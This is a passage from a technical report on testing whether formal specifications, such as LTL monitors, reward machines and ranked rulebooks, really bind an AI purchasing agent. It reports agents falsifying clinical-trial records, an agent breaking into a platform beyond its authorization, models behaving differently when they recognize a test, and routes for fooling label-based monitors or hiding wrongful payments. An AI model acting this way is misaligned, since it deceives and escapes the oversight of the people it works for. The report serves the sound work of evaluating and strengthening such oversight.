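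An experimenter could make almost any formal method look impressive by hiding the purchasing rules in a manual, so a fair baseline puts the rules in the instructions. Adding the LTL formula to a rule written in English probably helps little. Alamdari and colleagues gave language models seven temporal patterns in informal English, precise English, and precise English with the LTL formula, and no format reliably improved the models' judgment of whether a constraint held. Any advantage of the formal specification is more likely to come from using it in the reward or the monitor.

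Every blocked call also gives the agent a message and another turn, which could themselves change its behavior. Lee and colleagues faced a similar question about their prompts to continue, so they ran a version in which the software sent only a neutral marker line. With the marker line, violations differed significantly from the unprompted condition in only one of 24 combinations of model and rule position. A blocking experiment could use the same control by interrupting some harmless calls with a neutral notice.

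### Altering one obligation

The comparison between arms shows that rules of some kind matter. To show that behavior follows this particular specification, the experimenter can change one obligation, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

Suppose the altered version of the approval rule covers only invoices above $500. An agent that follows the specification should start taking early-payment discounts on small invoices and keep waiting for approval on large ones. It should treat flagged suppliers as before, apart from any knock-on effects of the different payments. If the agent still waits on every invoice, the likely cause is a general habit of caution.

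Loosening a rule is not conclusive on its own, because an agent may decline to do something that the rules permit. Lee and colleagues included versions of their tasks without the rule, in which circumstances permitted the same action. The models took it in 95.5% of the financial tasks but in only 67.3% of those that involved weakening a security control. The experimenter should therefore also tighten a rule in a way that departs from usual accounting practice, for example by accepting approvals only from the warehouse. If a manager approves a payment and the warehouse has not, an agent that follows the specification will wait, while one that has only learned usual office practice will pay.

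A third version can replace the formula with a logically equivalent one. Behavior should stay the same, and if it changes, the agent is responding to the notation. These tests need little compute for agents that take the formula as an input, like those of Vaezipoor and colleagues. With agents trained on one fixed reward machine, the experimenter has to compare several training runs per version to separate the effect of the alteration from chance.

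### Capable and tempted

The no-rules arm shows whether the agent is capable of the violation. If it never notices the early-payment discount, its clean record under the specification is not evidence that it follows the rule. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the rate at which models took the permitted action without a rule ranged from 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to 94.3% for GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Lee and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool, so some of its apparent compliance was failure to do the task. GLM 5.3's record is much better evidence of restraint, because it usually acted when permitted to and broke only 1.0% of the document rules under pressure.

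The temptation must be strong enough to produce violations in the no-rules arm. In ODCV-Bench, one assignment asks the agent to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when the records contain only 30 eligible patients. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 0% to 62.8%. When the prompt demanded the outcome instead of only describing the incentive, the violation rate was higher for Grok 4.20 (69.2% against 56.4%) but lower for GPT-5.5 (17.5% against 25.0%).

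Lee and colleagues increased the pressure by instructing agents to see the task through and sending them back to work up to six times. This raised violations of document rules from 32.2% to 43.6%, and of user-stated rules from 4.7% to 8.5%. In half of the runs that turned into violations under this pressure, the opening instruction was enough, because the violation came before any reminder to keep working. A purchasing agent that stops at the first obstacle would make the test easy, and companies are unlikely to deploy one.

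Recent models can do very well in tests that tempt them to exceed their authorization. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company built an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, partly because the model may be able to tell when it is being tested.

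### Whether the agent recognizes the test

An agent that believes the purchasing company is a simulation may spoil the result by behaving better than usual, because it thinks someone is watching, or worse, because it thinks no real money is at risk.

Models are good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents using tools. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models on a newer, different set of transcripts, with the newest model in each of the three commercial families scoring highest. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, so they do not show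 that recognition has declined. Both measure ability under direct questioning, and a model may never assess whether it is being tested during a purchasing task.

Counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested gives a poor estimate of how often it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open models. At each model's best layer, the classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But in at least 93.9% of the same models' answers to test questions, a judge found no sign that the model suspected a test.

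Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of misconduct tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked, in all three scenarios, that it was being tested, according to a passage from its 2025 system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models did.

It is less clear how much recognition changes behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behavior. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then restored its ordinary behavior by adjusting its activations. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. An experimenter still cannot assume that the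 effect is zero, particularly when some arms look more artificial than others. A perfect opportunity to break a rule may arouse more suspicion when it comes immediately after a list of four rules than when there is no list. The experimenter therefore needs to measure recognition separately in every arm.

Using real material helps keep the model from recognizing a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes methods that replay the beginning of a real conversation and let the model under test continue it. It reports that models identify these conversations as tests about as often as they do real traffic. Archived company correspondence could similarly supply the first weeks of the purchasing agent's work. But once the agent places an order that the real company never placed, the simulator has to invent the reply.

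To find out what makes the agent recognize the test, the experimenter can run ordinary purchasing days, without temptations, through the simulator. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used a similar method, running tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's everyday use of a coding agent inside the institute's test environment. If the agent recognizes the ordinary days as tests, the e-mails or the software are unconvincing and need work. If it becomes suspicious only when the cheap flagged supplier appears, the temptation is the cue. That is less damaging when real purchasing agents meet such offers about as often, because the same suspicion would then arise in real use.

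## Connecting the specification to images, text and tool calls

A reward machine or monitor takes only a sequence of labels as input. The purchasing agent's specification mentions valid invoices, approvals and payments, but the raw data are scans, e-mail threads and tool-call records, so some component has to turn these into yes-or-no labels. If that component makes a mistake, the machine or monitor can give the wrong result even though it applies the specification correctly.

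### What the guarantees assume

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound for every LTL formula, provided that the labeling function is perfect, meaning that it never assigns an incorrect proposition or omits a relevant one. Soundness here means that if the monitor reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it.

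A single mistake can undo the guarantee. For example, the approval rule for one invoice is (¬pay until approved) ∨ □¬pay, where the second part allows the agent to leave the invoice unpaid.

| Mistake in the labels | What happens to the formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An out-of-office reply counts as an approval | It becomes "true" permanently | The monitor accepts any later payment of that invoice |
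| A payment before approval gets no label | It stays as it was | The violation leaves no trace |
| A payment label appears without a payment | It becomes "false" | An honest agent has a violation on its record |

Alechina and Logan's result about optimal policies has the same condition, because the reward depends on the labeled trace.

### Four tasks with uncertain events

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies what happens when an agent has to estimate the labels. It cites 2023 experiments by Nodari and Cerutti, who found that existing reward-machine algorithms were brittle under label noise but offered no remedy.

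In Li and colleagues' framework, the agent cannot access the true labeling function. It can consult a component, such as a neural network, a sensor or a rule of thumb, that makes estimates from past observations and actions and may be wrong. The true labels still determine the reward during training, but the trained agent can run without them.

Two of their theorems help in choosing a test environment. Replacing one estimator with another can make learning easier, but it does not change the best achievable behavior, because an estimator only processes a history the agent already has. Withholding the true labels can change the best behavior only if part of the environment is hidden from the agent, because in a fully visible world the agent could in principle work out the labels itself. Random noise on the labels of a fully visible grid is therefore a milder challenge than a fact the agent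 cannot observe.

Li and colleagues used four tasks:

- In gold mining, a robot on a small grid has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain worthless iron pyrite, which the robot cannot reliably tell from gold. It has a fixed belief about each cell, and for one of the pyrite cells it puts the chance of gold at 0.6.
- In the traffic-light task, an agent drives along a road to collect a package and return home. Its camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light if it reverses into the intersection. Running a red light incurs a penalty, but only once the agent is home.
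- In the kitchen task, a cleaning agent may leave the house only when the dishes, the stove and the trash are all taken care of. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, and the agent cannot tell which until it enters the kitchen. Opening the kitchen door costs 0.05, as does each chore.
- In color matching, a simulated robot car receives the name of a color, has to touch only the pillar of that color, and then enters a portal. The colors come from a set of 18, and the car has to learn which color values go with which names. Touching a wrong pillar costs 0.2.

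They compared three ways of keeping track of the reward machine's state. With hard labels, the agent decides at each step which propositions hold and moves the machine as if there were no doubt. With independent probabilities, it maintains a belief b(u), the probability that the machine is in state u, and updates it by

b_new(u) = Σ b_old(u′) · p(σ),

where p(σ) is the estimated probability that σ is the current set of true propositions, and the sum covers every pair (u′, σ) that takes the machine to u. This treats each new estimate as unrelated to the earlier ones. With direct prediction, a model estimates the probability of each machine state from the whole history.

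For gold mining, Li and colleagues used the robot's fixed beliefs. For the other tasks, they trained neural networks on 2,000 episodes of random behavior per task, which included the true labels and machine states. The episodes totaled about 103,000 steps for the traffic light, 397,000 for the kitchen and 3.7 million for color matching. They also trained two agents for comparison, one with access to the true labels and one with a memory of past observations but no reward machine.

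Direct prediction did about as well as the true labels on all four tasks, while the agent with only a memory made little progress on any of them. The results of the other two methods depended on the task.

| Task | Hard labels | Independent probabilities | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and goes straight to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several different places |
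| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Does the chores |
| Color matching | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

### Counting the same evidence twice

The robot digs repeatedly because its probability update wrongly treats digs in the same cell as independent. Suppose it believes that a cell contains gold with probability 0.3. The update gives a 0.3 chance that the robot has gold after one dig, 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, which reaches 0.83 at five digs and 0.97 at ten. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so if the first dig brings up pyrite, every later dig will too, and the correct probability that the robot has gold stays at 0.3.

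In the kitchen task, the agent can make the same mistake by doing nothing. At each step outside, it gives each chore a 1/3 chance of being done and treats that chance as independent of earlier steps. After t steps, it therefore believes that the chore has been done at some point with probability 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, this is 0.98 for each chore and about 0.95 for all three together, while the true probability that all three were done from the start is 1/27, or less than 0.04. Because the agent already believes that the kitchen is clean, it has no reason to accept the penalty for opening the door.

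A purchasing agent could do this with a vague e-mail. Suppose a classifier gives "looks fine to me, let's talk Monday" a 0.3 chance of being an approval, and the monitor updates its probability of approval each time the agent opens the message. Five readings would raise that probability to 0.83, and a blocking monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would let the payment through. An agent could learn to reread messages like this by trial and error, without any plan to deceive. Deliberate attacks on the labels need separate tests.

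Independent updating also handles corrections poorly. In an example from Li and colleagues, an uninformative observation leaves a belief of one half that an event has occurred, and the next observation proves that it never did. The belief should fall to zero, but it cannot drop below one half because the machine has no transition out of the state it enters after the event. In the purchasing company, a second e-mail might reveal that the manager's approval was for a different invoice, and a tracker that only moves forward could not use that message.

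### The driver who reverses through the red light

The traffic-light result is the closest of the four to a failure to bind. The agent gains by breaking the rule because reversing through the intersection is faster than waiting. It cannot see the light, and the chance that the light is red at any given moment tends to be below 50%. With hard labels, the agent therefore concludes each time that it has not run a red light, and the machine stays in the state that represents no violation.

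The training reward came from the true labels, so the driver incurred the penalty when it got home after running a red light, but it still learned to reverse. Li and colleagues say this happened because the method cannot represent uncertainty about whether a violation has occurred. With independent probabilities, the agent registers some chance of a violation whenever it reverses, and it learns to face the light.

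More data would not have solved the problem, because a forward-facing camera cannot capture a light behind the car. Li and colleagues kept training the estimators on the agent's own behavior during reinforcement learning on this task and the kitchen task, to confirm that hidden information remains a difficulty even with practically unlimited data.

The same rounding happened to help in the kitchen, where a chore that is done with probability 1/3 counts as not done, so the agent goes in to check. Rounding to the likelier answer makes the agent cautious when the uncertain event would fulfill an obligation, but reckless when it would violate one. A labeling function that applies a 50% threshold to every proposition will therefore tend to miss rare violations.

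An agent can also reduce label errors, as in the color-matching task. The estimators were least certain when the car was near the distance at which it counts as touching a pillar, and only direct prediction tracked the machine state accurately on random drives. But all three methods produced a successful agent, because the car could drive closer. In the traffic-light task, by contrast, the trained driver moved to the one place where its camera was of no use. Label accuracy on random behavior was thus a poor guide to accuracy after training.

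Despite its results, direct prediction has practical drawbacks. The estimator learns the states of one particular machine, so the test for binding, which changes an obligation, requires training a new estimator. Estimators of individual propositions can be reused after the change. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the training data to learn, as wrongful payments would be in a well-run company.

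### Noisy sensors in 2026

Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the agent must also learn the reward machine. Each proposition has a sensor with a known sensitivity (the chance that it fires when the proposition is true) and specificity (the chance that it does not fire when the proposition is false). The method uses Bayes' rule to combine the sensor's output with how common the proposition is in the environment.

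Their example uses the office grid, where two of the 108 squares have coffee machines. A coffee sensor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 fires. The probability that the agent is really at a coffee machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Most squares have no coffee, so even rare false alarms account for about a third of all detections. If both figures were 0.9, the probability that a detection is correct would fall to about 0.15. Knowing that a labeling function is "99% accurate" is therefore of little use for judging its detections of a rare event without also knowing how often the event occurs.

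Prob-IRM learns the machine by sampling many definite traces from each uncertain one and searching for a simple machine that fits most of them. A single trace that contradicts the current machine might be a sensor error, so Prob-IRM searches for a new machine only when the average mismatch over many episodes passes a threshold. Parac and colleagues note that this approach risks discarding valid but rare behavior as noise, so they give more weight to uncommon kinds of outcome and add examples generated from the current machine.

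At sensor accuracies from 80% to 100%, Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines and better than a recurrent neural network without one. This is good evidence that agents can learn despite random sensor errors, at least on shorter sequences.

Prob-IRM's assumptions limit what it can show about obligations. It updates its belief in the same way as Li and colleagues' independent method, so it is also vulnerable to errors that repeat from step to step. It also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded or failed. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable when a supervisor, such as a person, can judge the outcome accurately. In the purchasing company, nobody can be certain that a run contained no wrongful payment, because the experiment is meant to determine that.

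Another difficulty is that Prob-IRM computes the reward from the agent's beliefs. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the agent receives at each step the increase in the believed probability of success minus the increase in the believed probability of failure. Before discounting and shaping, these rewards add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. If the gold-mining robot were rewarded this way, it would receive a total of 0.97 for ten digs at the doubtful cell followed by a trip to the depot, but 0.3 for one dig and the same trip. The extra digs, which wasted time for Li and colleagues' robot, would therefore increase this robot's reward.

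### Language models as labelers

A designer can also ask a general-purpose model whether a proposition holds, instead of training a classifier for each one. Li and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-4o on the traffic-light task. They gave it a picture of the grid and asked for the color of the cell containing a red triangle. Its answers were nearly as useful for tracking the machine state as those of a network trained on true labels. However, the question was very easy, and they tested GPT-4o only on recorded random drives, without training an agent on its labels.

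The 2026 experiments by Alamdari and colleagues used text. Six language models labeled the actions of other models in three settings: a logistics puzzle with one truck and 20 packages, a cooking game, and a science game in which the agent takes measurements with a thermometer.

| Labeling model | Truck puzzle | Cooking game | Science game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
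| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All six models predate 2026, so newer ones may do better. But in the truck puzzle the largest models were hardly more accurate than the smallest, which suggests that the difficulty was missing information. Whether an area of the truck is free depends on all the earlier loading and unloading, while the labeling prompt is about a single action. Similarly, even a highly capable labeler cannot tell from the current message alone whether someone has already paid an invoice.

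Even with these imperfect labels, a model for labeling combined with a formal monitor for timing detected violations better than models that judged the whole log alone, so this division of work seems sensible. The accuracy figures are still hard to apply to a purchasing test. They are averages over propositions, and in an office where 95% of invoices are valid, a labeler that always answers "valid" is 95% accurate but never catches an invalid one. The events in these games are also already in words, so the figures do not measure how well a model reads a stained or crooked scan.

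### Labels for the purchasing agent

Labeling some of the purchasing agent's propositions requires no perception. When the agent calls the payment tool with an invoice number and an amount, a few lines of code can label the call exactly, and the tool's reply shows whether the payment went through. "Valid invoice" is much harder to label. The labeler has to read the supplier, items and total from an image, match them to an order and a delivery note, and check that the company has not already paid another copy of the invoice.

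| Proposition | Evidence for the working labels | Kind of label | Source of the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order placed | Call to the ordering tool | Exact | The simulator's order book |
| Invoice paid | Call to the payment tool and its reply | Exact for that tool | The simulated bank's ledger |
| Supplier flagged | Supplier's name and the company's list | Exact if suppliers have fixed numbers; otherwise inferred | The simulator's record of who owns each supplier |
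| Invoice approved | E-mails from the manager | Inferred from text | The decision that the simulator assigned to the manager |
| Invoice valid | Scan, order and delivery note | Inferred from image and text | The data from which the simulator produced the scan |
| Wrongful payment reported | The agent's messages | Inferred from text | People who read the messages alongside the ledger |

A realistic test has to supply the raw scans and e-mails, and at least some obligations have to depend on propositions that someone must infer from them. An experimenter could make every row exact by giving the agent a database with a column called "valid", but the experiment would then test obedience under perfect perception, as the grid worlds do. Some of the evidence should also be missing when the agent first has to act, as with the light behind the reversing car.

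The purchasing agent needs a way to resolve its doubts, but using it should have a drawback. For example, the agent could telephone the manager but lose half a day of the discount period by doing so. The careful driver and the careful miner had ways to resolve their doubts, since the driver could face the light and the miner could try another cell. If the purchasing agent has no such option, the experiment cannot distinguish an agent that ignores uncertainty from one that has to guess.

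### Events missing from the list

The second half of Alamdari and colleagues' definition requires the labels to include every relevant proposition. This is difficult because the designer has to think of the propositions in advance, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to determine them all. Suppose "paid" is defined as true when the agent uses the payment tool. The agent could instead tell the supplier to charge the company's credit card, or buy store credit through the ordering tool. Either way, money would leave the company before approval, but every label would be correct by its definition and the formula would still be satisfied.

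Language models find such routes. Gemma 4 12B, for example, released a research grant through the exception path. A purchasing test should therefore include several ways to move money that the working labels do not cover. The reference labels should be based on effects, such as any fall in the company's balance or any new debt, because a list of forbidden tool calls would have the same omissions as the specification.

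### Error rates and an independent record

Each proposition needs separate error rates for missed events and for events that were labelled but did not happen. Li and colleagues reported precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real events detected) for each proposition. The propositions that mattered most for decisions, such as running a red light, were among the uncertain ones, which an average over all propositions could have hidden.

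These rates also determine when a violation benefits the agent, because the chance of detecting an early payment is the working labels' recall on early payments. The experimenter should measure recall on the early payments that trained agents make, since agents may learn to prefer the cases that the labels miss. Recall could be 0.95 on a random sample of invoices but 0.2 on the invoices the agent tends to pay early. Even low error rates can add up over a long run, so the experimenter should give the rates per step or per document.

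Measuring any of this requires reference labels that do not share the errors of the working labels. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that the labels are correct when both models rely on the same image. Suppose the working labels miss ten of 100 wrongful payments, and the experimenter checks them with a second language model that reads the same scans and also misses ten. If the two models err independently, they will have about one missed payment in common, and the check will expose the other nine errors. If both miss the same ten payments because those scans are smudged, the check will expose none of the errors.

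A simulator avoids this problem because it creates the facts before the documents. It can make invoice 4,117 a duplicate, record that fact where the agent cannot read it, and only then produce the scan. Alamdari and colleagues similarly scored their language-model labelers against programs that read each game's true state. For archived documents from a real company, the closest substitute is someone who can see the bank records and final accounts, which the agent did not have at the time.

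The test also must not use the reference labels to reward the agent. In their experiments, Li and colleagues based the training reward on the true labels, and they name removing that assumption as future work. Using true labels was reasonable for studying how an agent copes with uncertainty, but a company training a purchasing agent can base the reward only on its own imperfect labels. A test that rewards the agent using true labels could show that the specification binds the agent under conditions that no company can provide.

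An additional arm can use perfect labels, as Li and colleagues did with their comparison agent. In this arm, the reward machine or monitor receives the simulator's facts directly, and everything else stays the same. If the agent still pays early, better perception will not help, and the fault lies in the penalty, the training or the specification. If it pays early only when the labels come from the labeling function, the specification may be adequate and the labeling function needs repair.

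## Writing obligations that interact

Realistic obligations sometimes conflict, and even perfect labels do not fix a specification whose obligations conflict. A few rules that interact are a stronger test than 20 rules about unrelated things, such as the format of e-mails and the choice of courier, although the longer list can look more demanding. An agent can learn each unrelated rule separately. If it follows each one in 99% of runs, and its lapses are independent, it completes 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of runs without a violation. That figure measures how careful the agent is, but not what it does when obeying one rule makes another harder to obey.

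### The four obligations in LTL

The approval rule, (¬pay until approved) ∨ □¬pay, can be shortened to ¬pay W approved, where W means "weak until". Deadlines need extra propositions because LTL has no clock. Let lateᵢ become true at the first step after the 30-day deadline for invoice i, and overdueᵢ at the first step after the one-day deadline for reporting a wrongful payment. The simulator can supply both from its calendar.

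| Obligation | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Never pay an invoice before approval | ¬payᵢ W approvedᵢ |
| 2. Pay every valid invoice within 30 days | □(invoiceᵢ → ¬(¬payᵢ until lateᵢ)) |
| 3. Place no order with a flagged supplier until the company clears it | □(flaggedₛ → (¬orderₛ W clearedₛ)) |
| 4. Report any wrongful payment within one day | □(wrongfulᵢ → ¬(¬reportᵢ until overdueᵢ)) |

Here invoiceᵢ marks the arrival of a valid invoice, and wrongfulᵢ marks a payment without prior approval. The specification repeats the third formula for each supplier s and the others for each invoice i. The second formula is violated when an invoice arrives and stays unpaid past its deadline, so a violation is visible on day 31.

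A designer who turns these formulas into rewards should penalize violations instead of rewarding compliance. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, illustrate the problem with a simulated merchant who earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for each one sold at the market. A rule forbids taking wood from trees. The merchant complies at every step it spends elsewhere, so it would also collect a reward for compliance while staying among bandits. With γ = 0.9, the reward per step must exceed 103.1 to make the merchant leave the wood alone but stay below 60.0 to keep it from staying with the bandits, so no value does both. Neufeld and colleagues therefore write a formula for the violation and penalize it. For the second obligation, that formula is ◇(invoiceᵢ ∧ (¬payᵢ until lateᵢ)).

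### When the approver is away

Suppose an invoice arrives on day 1, and the only manager who can approve it is away for 30 days. The first obligation forbids payment before approval, which cannot come before day 31, but the second requires payment by day 30. An agent could follow either obligation perfectly when tested on it alone. The designer has four ways to settle the conflict.

If approval ranks above punctuality, the agent should wait for approval and pay on day 31. The agent could have avoided paying late only by paying without approval, which would have been worse, so the experimenter should count violations like this late payment separately in the log.

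**Exceptions.** The designer can rewrite the weaker rule so that it doesn't apply when approval fails to arrive before the payment deadline. The second formula becomes □(invoiceᵢ → (¬(¬payᵢ until lateᵢ) ∨ (¬approvedᵢ until lateᵢ))), and an agent that waits for approval violates nothing. But nothing then requires the agent to pay once the manager returns, so the rule needs a second deadline that starts at approval. An agent that profits from unpaid invoices could also trigger the exception deliberately by never forwarding invoices to the manager, so the exception should apply only if the agent promptly asked for approval.

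Each exception requires editing formulas by hand, which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* identifies as a source of human error. The paper instead uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which exceptions and priorities are separate rules. For example, one rule forbids proceeding at a red light, another permits a right turn when it is safe, and a third establishes that turning right counts as proceeding. The purchasing company could similarly add a rule that buying store credit counts as paying.

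**Weights.** Each violation can carry a numerical penalty, or weight, and the agent chooses the actions with the lowest total. Suppose an unapproved payment carries a penalty of 10 and a late one a penalty of 1. If a single invoice is awaiting approval, the agent waits, even if that makes the payment late. But if paying one unapproved bank fee would unfreeze the account needed to pay 11 approved invoices on time, the agent pays the fee, because 10 is less than 11. Enough minor violations can outweigh a major one unless the designer chooses weights that prevent it. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaces trial and error with an algorithm that computes the penalties needed to enforce a given ranking.

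The experimenter can declare the set of obligations unsatisfiable, meaning that no behavior is correct, and either remove the case or appoint a deputy approver. The agent does not have this option, because the invoice becomes late if it does nothing. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. Its method has no concept of infeasibility, since a car that faces only bad outcomes must still choose the least bad one.

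The experimenter has to choose among these before the first run. Otherwise, someone could describe either waiting or paying as compliance afterwards.

### Ranked rules from automated driving

Censi and colleagues developed their rulebooks at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. If a speed limit were scored only as kept or broken, a car that had already broken it could not improve its score by slowing down, so they suggest measuring the time spent above the limit. The rulebook then ranks some or all of the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y does.

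The same method works for the absent manager:

| Outcome by day 60 | Unapproved payments | Unreported wrongful payments | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and pay on day 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait and never pay | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Pay on day 30 and report it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay on day 30 and conceal it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If approval ranks first, reporting second and punctuality third, the table lists the outcomes from best to worst. If punctuality moves to the top, both early payments rank above both kinds of waiting. If the company has not ranked the rules, the rulebook still places paying on day 31 above never paying, and reporting above concealment, but it does not settle whether the agent should have waited. An experimenter can therefore score some behavior as wrong before the company resolves the main conflict.

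Censi and colleagues also prove that three changes preserve every strict preference a rulebook already established: adding a priority between rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a six-rule example to illustrate the difference between rules of equal rank and rules with no ranking between them.

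Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) use a larger and more recent rulebook in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark with 19 driving rules. They sort the rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and rank the groups, because 19 separate rules allow more than 10³⁵ orderings. To score a drive, they give each violated rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. Four strictly ranked obligations would have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top one is worse than breaking the other three together. This works because the score counts each rule once, however often the car breaks it. If the purchasing company counted every late invoice separately, eight would weigh as much as one unapproved payment.

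The right ranking can depend on the situation. An ambulance on duty, for example, may put progress ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. Chang and colleagues found that their default ranking agreed with human preferences between pairs of trajectories in about 81% of cases. Individual annotators typically agreed with the group's preference only about 84% of the time, so there was little room to do better with one fixed ranking. Fitting a ranking to each scenario raised agreement to about 85%. In one scenario where pedestrians came close to the car, the default ranking favored swerving, but people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that it matters who is responsible for the violation. People might similarly excuse a late payment if the manager caused the delay.

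These comparisons are good evidence that a ranked rulebook can express much of what people want. They do not test whether a trained agent would follow the ranking when a lower-ranked goal offered a high reward.

### Obligations that begin with a violation

The fourth obligation applies only after the agent or someone else has made a wrongful payment. Philosophers call such a requirement a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to place an order.

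These obligations have long been difficult for deontic logic, the logic of what ought to be, because they require reasoning about what someone should do in a situation that should not have arisen. Governatori (2014) explains a more basic problem with LTL in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. A designer might write (□¬wrongful ∧ wrongful) → ◇report, intending "if wrongful payments are forbidden and one happens, a report must follow". But □¬wrongful means that no wrongful payment happens now or later, so the condition contradicts itself. The formula is therefore true of every run, including one in which the agent pays wrongly every day and reports nothing. The fourth formula in the table avoids this by using only the event as its trigger.

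Governatori's main example shows a subtler failure. A fictional privacy act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the information before accessing it. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. An organization without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information. It never had permission to collect personal information, so its collection of medical information was illegal. About a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, all agreed.

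Governatori's LTL version adds a special operator for violations that a later action can excuse, but it still classifies the run as compliant. Its ban on collecting medical information applies only if nobody ever collects personal information, so violating the first prohibition cancels the second. Governatori does not rule out representing the act in LTL. Someone could list all the lawful runs and write formulas to match, but they would have to do the legal reasoning first.

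The purchasing company could make the same mistake with a rule that the agent may reorder from any supplier it had permission to pay. If the formula tests for "paid" instead of "approved", an unapproved payment allows the next order.

Penalties for separate violations handle the timing well, but they create a new incentive. Let F₁ be the penalty for a wrongful payment and F₄ the additional penalty for failing to report it. Suppose the working labels detect a wrongful payment with probability d, while a report makes detection certain. Reporting then costs F₁ and silence costs d(F₁ + F₄) on average, so a reward-maximizing agent reports only if

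F₄ > F₁(1 − d)/d.

If the chance of detection is 0.9, a penalty for failing to report of just over a ninth of F₁ is enough to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance is 0.2, the penalty has to be more than four times F₁. The designer could waive F₁ for agents that report, but then an agent could pay early and report it without any penalty.

An agent that follows the first obligation may never get a chance to break the fourth. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* solves this problem by forcing its agent to make a wrong move and then checking whether the secondary obligation holds in the resulting state. The purchasing experiment can similarly start some runs with an unapproved payment already in the ledger. Some of these payments should be the agent's own, since reporting a colleague's mistake may be easier than reporting its own.

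### Twenty invoices at once

Suppose there are 20 invoices, each unapproved, approved or paid. A single reward machine that tracks them all needs 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. A smaller machine would have to treat two different combinations of statuses as the same. Any two combinations differ on at least one invoice, and a payment or a missed deadline for that invoice would be a violation in one combination but not the other. If the machine also counts the days itself, each invoice needs at least 61 states (30 unapproved, 30 approved and one paid), and the total exceeds 10³⁵.

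Twenty separate machines need only three states each, 60 in all. A monitor can run them side by side and report which invoice caused a violation. A learner saves much less. In the 2025 method of Neufeld and colleagues, the learner's state combines the states of the environment and every obligation's automaton, so an agent that learns a table of values must still learn values for all the combinations. A neural network can take the 20 statuses as separate inputs and generalize across them, but it isn't guaranteed to do so correctly.

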